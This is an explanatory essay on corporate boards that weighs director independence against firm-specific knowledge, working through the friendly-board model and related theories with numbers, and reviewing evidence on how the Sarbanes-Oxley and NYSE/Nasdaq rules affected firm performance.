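# Independence and firm-specific knowledge on boards that oversee risk

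## What are independent directors for, and what do they lack?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its management. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay, and approves the company's largest decisions. For most directors this is a part-time job. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a sample of 508 of the largest American companies between 1989 and 1995. The average board had twelve directors and met seven or eight times a year, and the outside directors averaged more than three directorships each.

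Economists sort directors by their ties to the firm. Inside directors are also its executives or employees, and outside directors are not. Some outside directors, such as the company's lawyer or a banker who lends to it, still have good reason to keep management happy. Researchers call them "affiliated" or "gray" directors. An independent director is an outside director who also has no material business, family or recent employment tie to the firm, as the applicable rule defines it. The distinction between outside and independent directors is fairly new. *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007) reports that in 1962 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) described an outside director as anyone outside management, and that the term "independent director" came into use only in the 1970s, after a run of business failures and bribery scandals.

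### Monitoring, advising and the oversight of risk

Directors have two jobs, monitoring and advising. When they monitor, they check management's decisions and overrule them if necessary. When they advise, they offer expertise and judgment but leave the decision to management. For example, a director who tells the chief executive that a planned acquisition looks overpriced is advising, while a board that votes the acquisition down is monitoring.

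It is hard to observe from outside how much boards advise and how much they monitor. Adams and colleagues report a survey by Demb and Neubauer, mostly of directors outside the United States, in which 75% of respondents said they set strategy and overall direction, but only 45% said they oversaw or monitored top management. In Gordon's account, American boards moved from mainly advising to mainly monitoring over the second half of the twentieth century, and independence became more important as they did. Some evidence suggests that outside directors take monitoring seriously. Weisbach found in 1988 that, after poor performance, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs where outside directors dominated the board. This finding concerns discipline on behalf of shareholders and doesn't directly show whether those boards kept their firms out of danger.

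Risk oversight is the part of monitoring in which the board checks how management identifies, measures and limits serious risks. The board does not run the safeguards itself. In its current Listed Company Manual, the NYSE (2026) leaves assessing and managing risk to the chief executive and senior management. It requires the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, to discuss the policies that govern how they do this.

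Overseeing risk and maximising share value often call for the same decisions, since frauds and accidents destroy share value too. The two goals can conflict when part of the loss would fall on someone other than shareholders. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can start a project with a 99% chance of earning $100 million and a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose at most the $1 billion their shares are worth. Their expected gain is $99 million less $10 million, or $89 million. A board that cared only about share value would therefore approve the project, even though it has an expected loss of $101 million once all the damage is counted. Most research on boards measures share value or profit, and a finding that some kind of director raises either one does not show whether that director would have stopped this project.

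### What a director can know

A retired accountant on the board of a drug company can read its financial statements, and could do the same at an airline. This is general expertise, and the NYSE requires at least one member of every audit committee to have it in accounting or financial management. A former head of research at another drug company brings industry experience, which is knowledge gained by working in the same or a related industry and usable at many firms. She knows roughly how often late-stage trials fail and how research teams tend to present disappointing results. But the manager of the company's main trial knows things that neither director does, such as that one hospital has been enrolling the wrong patients and that the team running the trial has missed its last three deadlines. This is firm-specific knowledge, which is knowledge of one firm's projects, people and systems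 that is hard to get from outside it.

An outside director can learn about the firm, though with difficulty, by asking for documents, visiting the laboratory and talking to the staff. The information cost is the time, effort and access this takes, and it varies a great deal from firm to firm. Information asymmetry is the extent to which management knows more about the firm than the board does.

Ravina and Sapienza tested whether the asymmetry exists within boards by comparing the profits that inside and outside directors made from trading their own companies' shares. Adams and colleagues report that both groups beat the market, but the insiders beat it by more. So outside directors know things that the public does not, but they know less than the executives on their boards. The test detects only knowledge that moves a share price, so it cannot show how large the gap is on matters such as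 the state of a firm's safety procedures.

### Why independence and knowledge pull apart

The ties that give a director knowledge of the firm also make it harder for that director to challenge the people who run it. An inside director learns about the firm by working there, but reports to the chief executive. Insiders could help by telling outside directors bad news, and one theoretical model of boards relies on this. Adams and colleagues doubt that insiders do this often. They cite Sherron Watkins, the best-known whistle-blower at the energy company Enron, who took her concerns to the chief executive rather than the outside directors.

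Independent directors have less to lose by challenging management. But most of their information about the firm comes from the managers they are supposed to check, who may have reasons to withhold some of it. In a model by Adams and Ferreira, a chief executive shares information only with a board that is not too independent.

One objection to this picture is that formal independence may be worth little. Critics whom Gordon cites argue that directors and executives come from the same social class and feel loyal to one another whatever their formal ties. American courts have mostly not accepted this argument. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2004 that friendship alone does not cast reasonable doubt on a director's independence. If the critics are right, a firm that gives up inside knowledge for independence can get directors who are less willing to challenge executives than the label "independent"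 suggests.

Gordon himself raises the opposite objection, that outsiders' lack of inside knowledge matters less than it used to. He argues that as disclosure rules tightened and more analysts followed companies, share prices came to reflect more information, so a director could judge management by the price without knowing the business intimately. On this view, insiders are if anything too attached to the firm's own account of its prospects. This is a good argument about share value, but it looks much weaker for risk. A share price reflects what investors know and what they stand to lose, so it is a poor guide to a hazard that management has not disclosed, or to one whose harm would fall on other people.

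### The American rules of 2002 and 2003

American rule-makers firmly backed independence. After the accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. Section 301 applies only to the audit committee, whose members must all be independent. A member may not accept any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, apart from pay for serving as a director, or be an "affiliated person" of the company or its subsidiaries.

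The better-known requirement, that independent directors make up a majority of the whole board, came from the stock exchanges. The NYSE and Nasdaq proposed new listing rules in 2002, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved them on 4 November 2003. Under the approval order (Federal Register, 2003), an NYSE company also had to fill its pay and nominating committees entirely with independent directors, and its non-management directors had to meet regularly without executives present. Nasdaq allowed more flexibility on committees. Most companies had to start complying by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004 or by 31 October 2004, whichever came first (*SEC Finally Blesses NYSE/Nasdaq Governance*, 2003).

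Under the NYSE rules, a director counts as independent only if the board determines that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Some ties rule a director out automatically, in most cases for three years after they end:

- employment at the company, or a close relative's service as one of its executives;
- more than $100,000 a year in direct pay from the company, beyond director's fees (the limit is now $120,000);
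- work for the company's auditor;
- an executive post at a firm where one of the company's own executives helps to set pay;
- a job at a firm whose dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater.

Owning shares, even a large stake, does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent, because the NYSE's stated concern is independence from management. A company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes does not need a majority of independent directors, but it must still follow the audit committee rule.

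The rules set few requirements for what directors must know. Audit committee members must be able to understand financial matters, and NYSE companies must publish guidelines on directors' qualifications, orientation and access to management. No rule requires directors to have industry experience or any familiarity with the firm. Former employees, the outsiders most likely to have firm-specific knowledge, must even wait three years before they can count as independent.

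*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) tracks large American companies from 1996 to 2005. The share of companies with a majority of independent directors rose from about 76% in 2000 to 94% in 2005. The average share of independent directors on a board rose from around 60% in the late 1990s to 71% in 2005. The rules sped up a trend that had begun decades earlier. Gordon estimates that independent directors held about 20% of seats on large boards in 1950 and 75% in 2005.

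Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied who the new directors were at more than 8,000 companies. Firms tended to add outsiders and keep their insiders, so boards grew. Lawyers, academics, financial experts and retired executives took a larger share of seats, while sitting executives of other firms took a smaller one. Audit committees met more than twice as often as before. Directors were therefore putting in more hours, and more of them had general expertise, but the study did not measure how well they understood the companies they oversaw.

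### Measuring performance

Studies of whether independent directors do any good need a measure of firm performance. A common one is return on assets, which is a firm's annual profit divided by the value of its assets. Duchin and colleagues use operating income before depreciation as the profit figure, so a firm with $1.2 billion of such income and $10 billion of assets has a return on assets of 0.12, or 12%.

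Tobin's Q is the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value, which is the value shown in its accounts. Markets price shares rather than whole firms, so researchers estimate the market value of the assets by taking their book value, subtracting the book value of the shareholders' stake and adding the stake's market value. (Duchin and colleagues also subtract deferred taxes.) If a firm's accounts show $10 billion in assets and a shareholders' stake of $4 billion, and its shares trade for $9 billion in total, then Q is (10 − 4 + 9) ÷ 10, or 1.5. Researchers usually take a Q above 1 as partly a sign of good management.

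Return on assets is based on the past year's earnings, while Tobin's Q also reflects investors' expectations about the future. Both measure value to investors. A firm that runs a hidden risk will score better on both than a careful competitor until the risk causes an accident.

### Why a plain correlation misleads

Many studies have compared firms to see whether those with more independent boards perform better. Hermalin and Weisbach (2001) reviewed the results in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* and concluded that board composition is not related to corporate performance. Composition may still matter, because firms do not get their boards at random.

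A hypothetical firm that is easy to understand from outside but has a weak business does best with 80% outsiders on its board, which gives it a Q of 1.4. Another has a strong business that outsiders struggle to follow, and does best with 50% outsiders and a Q of 2.0. If each firm has the board that suits it, a line through the two points slopes downward, as though adding 30 percentage points of outsiders lowered Q by 0.6. Yet if the weaker firm cut its outsiders to 50%, its Q would fall below 1.4, because 80% is the best share for that firm. Adams and colleagues make this argument with a pair of diagrams, and warn reformers that a board that looks badly designed may be the best available answer to a problem the observer cannot see.

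Causation can also run from performance to the board. In a 1998 model by Hermalin and Weisbach, a chief executive who has done well is hard to replace and can bargain for higher pay and a board that watches less closely. The directors concede more on independence than on pay, because they think their present degree of independence is about right and a small move away from it would do little harm, whereas every extra dollar of pay is a full dollar lost. Successful firms then end up with less independent boards, which could be misread as evidence that weak oversight made them successful. The evidence for this bargaining is decent but not uniform. Boone and colleagues found less independent boards where the chief executive had served longer, as the model predicts, while Baker and Gompers found no significant link with length of service. Poor performance can also make a board more independent,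 when a firm in difficulty brings in outsiders to put things right, and the more independent board then appears in the data next to the firm's bad results.

To get round this, researchers look for a natural experiment, which is an event outside the firms' control that changes some of their boards but not others, for reasons unrelated to how each firm is doing. The rules of 2002 and 2003 are the best-known example. Some companies already met them and had little to change, but 36% of the firms that Duchin and colleagues studied did not comply in 2000. The researchers used a firm's earlier failure to comply to predict how much its board had to change, then related only that predicted change to later performance. This excludes changes that a firm made for its own reasons. In the published version of the paper, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) describe the resulting estimates as largely free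 of the problem of mutual causation. They found that the effect of adding outsiders depended on how hard the firm was to understand.

The experiment is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because firms chose their own boards, and those that fell short in 2000 may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their later results. As Linck and colleagues point out, the rules also arrived when share prices were falling, a recession had begun and the scandals had changed what everyone expected of directors. Those shocks hit all companies, so they bias the comparison only if they affected the non-compliant ones more or less than the others, which is difficult to rule out.

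## When will a chief executive share information with an independent board?

A chief executive who tells her board everything she knows will get better advice, but she will also make it easier for the board to overrule her, because directors who understand a project can see what is wrong with it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this choice mathematically and concludes that shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendly board, because the chief executive will tell it more. A friendly board is less independent of management and therefore monitors it less intensively. The conclusion is about shareholder value, not safety. The version below is for a unitary board, where the same directors advise and monitor, though the paper also covers two-tier boards.

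### The set-up

Suppose a firm has to decide how big a new factory should be. The best size depends partly on what the chief executive knows about the firm and partly on a judgment the directors can add from their own experience, but only after she has explained the situation to them. Shareholders lose the square of the difference between the size the firm builds and the best size, so missing by 0.2 costs them four times as much as missing by 0.1.

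Four quantities drive the model:

- I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to take a decision away from the chief executive.
- g is the chief executive's bias. She wants a factory that is bigger by g than the one that is best for shareholders.
- b is her private benefits of control, which is what she gains from being the one who decides, apart from any gain to shareholders.
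- c is the chance that only she has the information about the firm. Otherwise the board has it too, and she has nothing to hide.

Shareholders move first and choose I. The chief executive then learns about the firm and decides whether to tell the board. Next the board decides how hard to monitor, which in this model means choosing the probability that it takes control of the decision. If it takes control, it picks the size. Otherwise the chief executive does, with the board's advice if she has briefed it.

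The chief executive's payoff is b if she makes the decision, minus the square of the difference between the factory's size and the size she prefers. The board wants what shareholders want, but taking control from her requires effort and is unpleasant.

### How much the advice is worth

Suppose the directors' judgment is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chief executive's best guess without advice is 1/2, and the average squared error of that guess is 1/12, or about 0.0833. This is σM², the uncertainty without advice.

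Advice reduces the uncertainty but cannot remove it. The directors know that she will add g to whatever they recommend, so they are tempted to recommend something too small. She knows this and discounts what they tell her. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 how much information this kind of advice can convey. If g is 0.05, the board can credibly tell her only which of three ranges contains the right answer. From lowest to highest, the ranges are about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13 wide. The lowest is the widest because she has the most reason to distrust advice to build small.

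The uncertainty that remains after advice is σε². *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) gives the standard formula for N ranges as 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3. With three ranges and g = 0.05, this is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.0159, so good advice removes about four-fifths of the uncertainty.

### How hard the board monitors

A fully briefed board that takes control will choose the best size, so shareholders lose nothing. If the board leaves the decision to the chief executive, she follows imperfect advice and adds her own bias, and shareholders' expected loss is σε² + g². Shareholders therefore gain that amount, on average, when the board takes control.

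Call the probability of stepping in p, and let the cost to the board be p²/2I, so that a more independent board pays less for the same amount of monitoring. The board maximises p(σε² + g²) − p²/2I, which gives:

p = I(σε² + g²)

A board that she has kept in the dark is in a different position. It has no useful judgment to contribute, so the expected loss includes σM² whoever decides. All it can do by taking control is remove her bias, which is worth g². Its monitoring intensity is therefore:

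q = Ig²

With g = 0.05, a fully independent board takes control 1.8% of the time if the chief executive has briefed it and 0.25% of the time if she hasn't. Briefing the board makes her about seven times as likely to lose the decision.

### When she talks

If the chief executive shares her information, her expected payoff is (1 − p)(b − σε²) − pg². If she withholds it, she expects (1 − q)b − qg² − σM². Substituting the two monitoring intensities and subtracting the payoff from silence from the payoff from candour leaves:

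(σM² − σε²) − Iσε²(b − σε²)

The advice is worth σM² − σε² to her, and the rest of the expression is the price she pays for it in lost control. The price rises with the board's independence and with how much she enjoys being in charge. She shares her information as long as the board's independence is no higher than:

I′ = (σM² − σε²) / (σε²(b − σε²))

The chief executive informs a board only if its independence is at or below I′. When b = 4 and g = 0.05, I′ is about 1.06, so she informs even a fully independent board, whose independence is 1. When b = 10, I′ is about 0.42, so she doesn't inform a board more independent than that.

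In the model's unitary board, all directors have the same level of independence, and the chief executive either informs all of them or withholds from all of them. Her choice depends on how the board as a whole will behave once it knows. It is therefore wrong to say of the unitary board, as summaries of the model sometimes do, that managers confide in the directors who advise them and not in the ones who monitor them. Within this model, a firm could not fix the problem by adding a couple of friendly directors for her to confide in while the rest stay tough.

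### What shareholders do about it

Shareholders gain from monitoring and don't bear the board's cost of doing it, so they would want a fully independent board if independence didn't affect what the chief executive reveals. When b is low, they can have both independence and information. With g = 0.05, the chief executive shares information with a fully independent board until b reaches about 4.25.

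Above that, they have two options. They can appoint a friendly board with independence of exactly I′, which is the most independent board she will still share information with. I′ falls from 0.42 at b = 10 to 0.21 at b = 20 and 0.04 at b = 100, so this board has to be friendlier as b rises. Or they can give up her candour and appoint a fully independent board. She will then keep quiet whenever she alone has the information, which happens with probability c, but the board will monitor her at full strength the rest of the time.

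This is why the best level of independence first falls as b rises and may then jump back to 1. Lowering independence a little at a time keeps the chief executive sharing information, but eventually the board is so weak that shareholders would rather have stronger monitoring than her information. They may as well then make the board fully independent, because a board even slightly more independent than I′ learns no more from her than a fully independent one does.

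As a result, firms where the chief executive tells the board everything and firms where she tells it as little as she can both end up with fully independent boards. Somebody who only counted independent directors couldn't tell the two kinds of firm apart.

Whether the jump happens depends heavily on c. With g = 0.05, it happens only if c is below about 0.5%, because monitoring is worth little when the chief executive wants almost the same thing as shareholders. With g = 0.2 and c = 0.1, full independence is best until b reaches about 0.43. The best level then falls to about 0.69 as b rises to 0.59, before returning to 1.

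The table shows how lopsided the small-bias case is by comparing three boards at b = 10 and g = 0.05 when only the chief executive has the information.

| Board | Chance the board takes control | Expected loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent, if she told it everything (she won't) | 1.8% | 0.0181 |
| Independence of 0.42, with her information | 0.8% | 0.0183 |
| Fully independent, without her information | 0.25% | 0.0858 |

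In this example, shareholders lose 0.0002 from giving up more than half of the board's independence, but more than 300 times as much from losing the information. The friendly board also takes control about three times as often as the independent board that knows nothing.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The result holds only when the conflict of interest, g, is small. As g grows, the chief executive trusts the board's advice less and benefits less from it, so she has less reason to share information. At g = 0.05 she tolerates a fully independent board until b is about 51 times σM². At g = 0.2 the limit is about five times. Once g reaches 0.25, the board cannot credibly tell her anything, σε² equals σM², and I′ is zero. A friendly board then gets shareholders no information, so they should want full independence. The case for a friendly board therefore applies to executives who broadly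 want what shareholders want. It is little help with executives who badly want something else, whom a board most needs to restrain.

Judging by the small-bias numbers, the problem may also be rarer than the model's reputation implies. At b = 10, the chief executive values being in charge at 120 times the average loss from making the decision with no advice. Some founders may value control that much, but that is a strong assumption about an ordinary executive.

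Adams and Ferreira also rule out a contract that forces disclosure. This is reasonable up to a point, since a board can't easily punish a chief executive for hiding something it doesn't know about. But a board that can talk to staff below her, or commission its own audit, will sometimes learn what she knows without her help. This corresponds to a lower c in the model, and shareholders then lose less from full independence because the board depends less on her goodwill. Shareholders can also use pay to reduce her bias.

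The meaning of "friendly" also matters. In this model, a friendly director wants exactly what shareholders want but finds it harder to confront the chief executive. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2021), in *The value of board commitment*, point out that in their own approach a friendly director instead shares some of the chief executive's taste for large projects. Real friendly directors are probably a mixture of the two. If they have also come to share her view of which risks are acceptable, giving them more information won't make them intervene.

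The model measures only shareholders' losses, and the best board for shareholders need not be the best one for people whom the firm could harm. At g = 0.2 and b = 2, the friendliest board that shareholders need has independence of about 0.19. If the chief executive alone has the information, shareholders prefer this board to a fully independent one, because their expected loss is 0.099 rather than 0.122. But the friendly board takes control only 1.9% of the time, while the uninformed independent board does so 4% of the time. Somebody worried mainly about an oversized and dangerous project might well choose the independent board, which knows less but takes control more often. At g = 0.05 the same person would choose the friendly board, so the model doesn't settle which board is better for limiting risk.

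### What directors say

Boardroom conversations are private, so the most direct evidence comes from asking the people in them. For *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, Adams (2009) sent a questionnaire to all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of publicly traded Swedish companies. She received answers from 502 directors and 126 chief executives or their deputies, covering 250 of the 286 firms. Directors rated their agreement with a series of statements, some about a recent strategic decision, on a scale from 1 to 6.

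On average, the directors thought management had given them enough information about that decision (4.8 out of 6). They tended to agree that the chief executive asked them for advice (4.0), and mostly disagreed that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy (2.5).

Adams then found that advising and information go together. Each extra point on the advice question went with about 24% higher odds of a higher information rating, after allowing for the director's age, length of service, industry and number of board seats, and for the size of the firm and its board. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors were less likely to have spoken up in the discussion and felt that management valued their views less. Similarly, chief executives valued directors' input more when they often asked for advice, and less when they thought the board was mostly there to evaluate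 them.

The survey gives less support to the part of the friendly-board model that matters most for independence, the claim that chief executives share less with directors who monitor them. Directors who leaned towards monitoring did not report receiving significantly less information than the others. Monitoring was linked to less information only among directors whose main employer was in the firm's industry, and the statistical evidence for that link was weak. Friendship with the chief executive was associated with a bigger advisory role (about 52% higher odds of a higher rating for each point of friendship), but had no detectable relation to monitoring. That is mildly reassuring about friendly directors, and it fits badly with the idea that friendliness works by making directors monitor less strictly.

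The question about information has a more basic weakness, which is that directors can judge whether they felt well informed but can't know what management left out. If a chief executive hides things skilfully, the directors will still be satisfied. Adams didn't ask chief executives whether they had provided enough information, because she doubted they would admit it if they hadn't. Directors and chief executives did disagree about who usually made the final decision on strategy, which is easier to observe. Directors thought the board did, while chief executives thought management did.

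The direction of causation is also unclear. An executive might inform a director because she wants his advice, or ask for his advice because he is already well informed. The survey also compares individual directors, while the model is about whole boards. Under Swedish law and practice, no more than one senior manager may sit on a board and the chief executive can't chair it, so the survey provides little evidence about boards with several insiders. Adams suggests that some dependence between directors and managers may raise firm value, but she tested directors' perceptions, not firm value or risk.

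She also reports a 2008 study by Schmidt that does measure shareholder value. Schmidt found that returns from takeovers were higher where directors had social ties to the chief executive, provided that the firm strongly needed advice (for example, because it was buying a company in another industry). The model predicts this, though the result concerns investors' returns and not risk.

### Boards that can find things out for themselves

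In the friendly-board model, a board has only the information it already holds and whatever the chief executive chooses to share. Several later models let directors gather information themselves, which changes the results.

In the 2010 paper by Baldenius and colleagues, each director is either a monitor or an adviser. Monitors try to uncover what the chief executive already knows, while advisers look for relevant facts she doesn't have. Board size is fixed, so more monitors mean fewer advisers. Shareholders choose the mix and whether the chief executive or the board makes the investment decision.

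When the chief executive's bias is small, shareholders leave the decision to her. As the bias grows, they add monitors, since a board that has discovered her information can veto a choice that doesn't fit it. Once the bias is large enough, the board does better to make the decision itself. The advisers' discoveries then become more valuable, because the board can act on them directly instead of having to convey them to a chief executive who partly distrusts it. So the best share of monitors drops suddenly, then starts to rise again. A researcher who expected worse conflicts always to go with more monitors could easily read the drop as a mistake by the firm.

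In the model, a chief executive who picks her own directors avoids monitors when her bias is small. But if her bias is just large enough for shareholders to want the board in charge, she prefers more monitors than shareholders do. A board full of monitors has few ideas of its own, so it is more willing to leave the decision with her, and she would rather decide under close watch than have the board decide.

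Baldenius and colleagues infer that a rule like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which pushes boards towards monitoring, can raise shareholder value only if the chief executive's bias is small. The published version, *Board composition and CEO power* (2014), keeps this conclusion and warns that such rules can do harm exactly when the conflict is severe. The friendly-board model implies something close to the reverse, that full independence does no damage when the conflict is severe. The models disagree because in Adams and Ferreira's, a tougher board loses the chief executive's candour, which is worth having only if the conflict is mild, while in Baldenius and colleagues', a board with more monitors loses its own creativity, which is worth most when the board has to decide for itself.

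Neither conclusion directly gives a rule about independent directors. Baldenius and colleagues warn against equating monitors or advisers with insiders or outsiders. For example, an outsider who used to run a start-up is likely to be an adviser, and a former regulator is likely to be a monitor.

They also let the chief executive choose how complicated the project is. A more complicated project gives her a bigger information advantage, and if the advantage is big enough, the board leaves the decision to her. In their numerical example, this works for a wide range of biases, from 0.17 to 0.97, when she can increase the range of her private information from 2 to 3.5. Shareholders can sometimes prevent this by appointing mostly advisers at the outset, because everyone then knows that the board will insist on deciding. Management can therefore sometimes widen the gap in knowledge between itself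 and the board, and may have an interest in doing so.

### The case for an antagonistic board

Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2019) looked at directors who lean one way or the other. A friendly board communicates well with the chief executive but does less digging of its own. An antagonistic board gets less from her, and works harder to find things out because it can't rely on her. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), a summary by the same three economists, gives the condition that separates the two. If the chief executive is well informed, shareholders should lean towards a friendly board, because she has a lot to tell. If she isn't, they should lean towards an antagonistic one. They should also prefer a less friendly board when information is cheap for directors to obtain. (The economists cite OpenAI's board, which briefly removed its chief executive, as an extreme example of antagonism.)

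This supports the friendly-board result for firms that are hard to understand from outside, where the chief executive presumably knows much more than the directors. In this model, shareholders who want candour tend to choose both a friendly board and a large grant of shares for the chief executive, since owning shares makes her less inclined to expand the firm when that would lower its value. Critics usually take a friendly board and a well-paid executive as signs that management has captured the directors, and it is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

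Shareholders no longer prefer a friendly board if the board can bind itself in advance. In the 2021 model by Baldenius and colleagues, the board announces a decision rule before hearing from the chief executive, such as a spending limit below which she may do as she likes. Her choice within the limit reveals some of what she knows, and she need not fear that the board will use it to overrule her. Shareholders then never need a friendly board to get her to share information, and they always choose a neutral or mildly antagonistic one, which has more reason to investigate.

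Binding rules can leave shareholders worse off, however, if the chief executive doesn't know much to begin with, because a board that expects to learn from her choices investigates less itself. Rules must also be based on something the board can verify. The paper suggests that commitment is easier in firms with a lot of physical plant, because outsiders find it hard to verify intangible investments. A spending cap on a factory is simple to enforce, but a limit on how risky a research programme may become is much harder to write down, so the firms with the largest knowledge gap may be the least able to use binding rules.

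All of these models start with a chief executive who already has the information. In *How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?*, Gregor and Michaeli (2021) assume instead that she first has to decide what to find out. They find that she prepares a more informative report when the board is less friendly, which is the opposite of the friendly-board model's result.

Suppose 30 out of 100 possible projects would gain shareholders $10 million each, the other 70 would lose them $10 million each, and the chief executive wants to do them all. She can't fake the results of a study, but she can choose how accurate a study to order. A neutral board approves a project if it is at least as likely to be good as bad, so she orders a study that passes all 30 good projects along with 30 bad ones, and shareholders make nothing overall. A more sceptical board insists on an expected gain of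 at least $5 million per project, which requires a 75% chance that the project is good. She must then order a more accurate study that passes the 30 good projects but only 10 bad ones, and shareholders gain $200 million.

In the full model the board can also investigate, though this takes effort. The chief executive makes her report just precise enough that the board chooses not to. The directors then rely entirely on management's information, as they would in a captured firm, but the threat of an investigation makes that information more precise. The threat is weaker when directors are busy or when the industry is young and has few outside sources of information, so shareholders are then more likely to settle for a friendly board. Shareholders are also limited in how hostile a board they can appoint, because very sceptical directors gain little from approving anything and may decline to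 serve.

Which model fits a firm better depends on where its information comes from. The friendly-board argument suits a chief executive who has run the business for years and already knows the relevant facts. Gregor and Michaeli (2025), in *Board bias, information, and investment efficiency*, suggest that an executive is more likely to control what information gets collected when a project is novel, such as one that explores a new technology. She then decides which tests to run, and a board that is hard to convince gives her a reason to run better ones. This relies on the board seeing the results as they are. If she can run several tests and show the directors only the flattering one, a sceptical board again depends on her to disclose the others.

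## Do independent directors perform worse where information is costly?

Most of the models above imply that a director's value depends on how much the director can find out. Duchin and colleagues tested this on companies that had to add independent directors because of the American rule changes. Performance improved at the companies that were easy to understand from outside and worsened at those that were hard to understand. Across all firms the two effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier researchers kept finding that board composition made no difference.

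This finding is unusually direct evidence of a tradeoff between independence and knowledge, though it concerns shareholder value rather than risk. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimates seem too large, and the result no longer held when two other researchers repeated the comparison with more similar firms.

### The critical information cost

Duchin and colleagues start from a simple model that draws on earlier ones by Raheja and by Harris and Raviv. In this model, a firm's value depends on the information cost, C, and on whether insiders or outsiders control the board. A higher cost lowers the firm's value under either kind of board, but lowers it more under outsiders, who have more to learn. The firm is therefore worth more under outsiders until the cost reaches a critical level, C*, and more under insiders above that level.

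Suppose a firm is worth 100 − C under insiders and 110 − 3C under outsiders, in millions of dollars. The two values are equal at the critical cost, C = 5. In the model, however, the chief executive picks the board, and she gets a private benefit from insider control. If that benefit is worth $4 million to her, she accepts outsiders only when they add more than $4 million to the firm's value, which requires C to be below 3.

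Suppose a new rule requires every firm to have outsider control. Firms with C below 3 already have it. A firm with C = 4 rises from $96 million to $98 million, because the rule overrides a chief executive who was protecting herself. A firm with C = 8 falls from $92 million to $86 million, because insider control was the better choice for it.

In the model, even a self-protective chief executive appoints fewer outsiders when information is costly, because they would then do the firm less good. So finding that hard-to-understand firms have more insiders doesn't show that their boards are well designed, which is why the researchers needed a forced change.

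The model limits how much a rule can help a firm, but it does not limit the losses in the same way. In the example, no firm gains more than $4 million, because a firm that stood to gain more would already have appointed outsiders.

### Three measures from analysts' forecasts

Nobody can observe a director's information cost directly. Duchin and colleagues looked instead at share analysts, whose job is to understand companies from outside, and built three measures from their forecasts of quarterly earnings:

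- the number of analysts who publish forecasts for the firm, since more coverage should mean that more information is available;
- the forecast error, which is the gap between the average forecast and the earnings the firm then reports;
- the dispersion of the forecasts, which is how far the analysts disagree with one another.

If three analysts forecast earnings of $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20 a share and the firm reports $0.80, the forecast error is $0.30 and the dispersion (the standard deviation of the forecasts) is $0.10. The researchers scaled both by the firm's assets. Large firms attract more analysts whatever their business, so the researchers adjusted the number of analysts for firm size when they combined the three measures. The index averages a firm's percentile rank on each measure, and a high value means that information is costly.

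Although the researchers write of outside directors, they counted only independent ones.

### The two-stage estimate

The main test relies on the audit committee rule rather than the better-known rule requiring an independent majority on the board. Only about half of the firms whose audit committees did not meet the rule in 2000 also lacked an independent majority on the whole board.

The first stage uses whether a firm complied in 2000 to predict the change in its share of independent directors. In the July 2007 draft, which covers about a thousand firms at this stage, non-compliant firms raised that share by 11.3 percentage points more than the others by 2005, after controlling for board size, debt, age and market value.

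The second stage relates the predicted change in the board to the change in performance between 2000 and 2005, and lets the effect vary with the index of information cost. The index runs from 1 to 3 in the draft. For return on assets, the estimated effect of going from no independent directors to a board made up entirely of them is:

0.629 − 0.340 × index

At a firm with low information costs, where the index is 1, the effect of the share of independent directors on return on assets is 0.289. Increasing that share by ten percentage points (one seat on a board of ten) therefore raises return on assets by about 2.9 points. At a firm with high information costs, where the index is 3, the effect is −0.391, so the same change lowers return on assets by about 3.9 points. The effect at a firm in the middle is too small to distinguish from zero.

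The published estimates are about half as large as those in the draft. Tung (2011) reports the main published estimates in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, and the table lists them beside the draft's. The published figures compare firms in the lowest quarter of information costs with firms in the highest.

| Effect of ten points more independent directors | 2007 draft | 2010 paper |
|---|---|---|
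| Return on assets, low information cost | +2.9 points | +1.3 points |
| Return on assets, high information cost | −3.9 points | −1.7 points |
| Tobin's Q, low information cost | +19% | +8.1% |
| Tobin's Q, high information cost | −31% | −15.8% |
| Share returns, low information cost | +88 points over five years | +3.8 points a year |
| Share returns, high information cost | −69 points over five years | −2.4 points a year |

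The claim also changed between versions. In the January 2008 abstract, Duchin and colleagues described outside directors as "ineffective" where information is costly. In the published abstract, they returned to the stronger claim that performance gets worse.

The draft's evidence that independent directors harm hard-to-understand firms is somewhat stronger than its evidence that they benefit easy-to-understand ones. When Duchin and colleagues replaced the index with each of the three measures in turn, the effect of adding independent directors always became less favourable as information cost rose, and this was statistically significant in eight of nine tests. But when they used forecast error or dispersion alone, extra independent directors improved only share returns at the firms analysts found easiest to predict, with no reliable gain in return on assets or Tobin's Q.

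The new directors might also have differed from the old ones in ability. Tung reports that the published paper controlled for directors' financial expertise, academic posts and jobs as executives or consultants elsewhere. The main result held, and expertise had no detectable effect on performance. Tung takes this to suggest that independent directors' monitoring matters more than their advice, because expertise should help more with advising than with monitoring. But the categories used for directors' backgrounds are broad, and none identifies people who know the firm's own industry.

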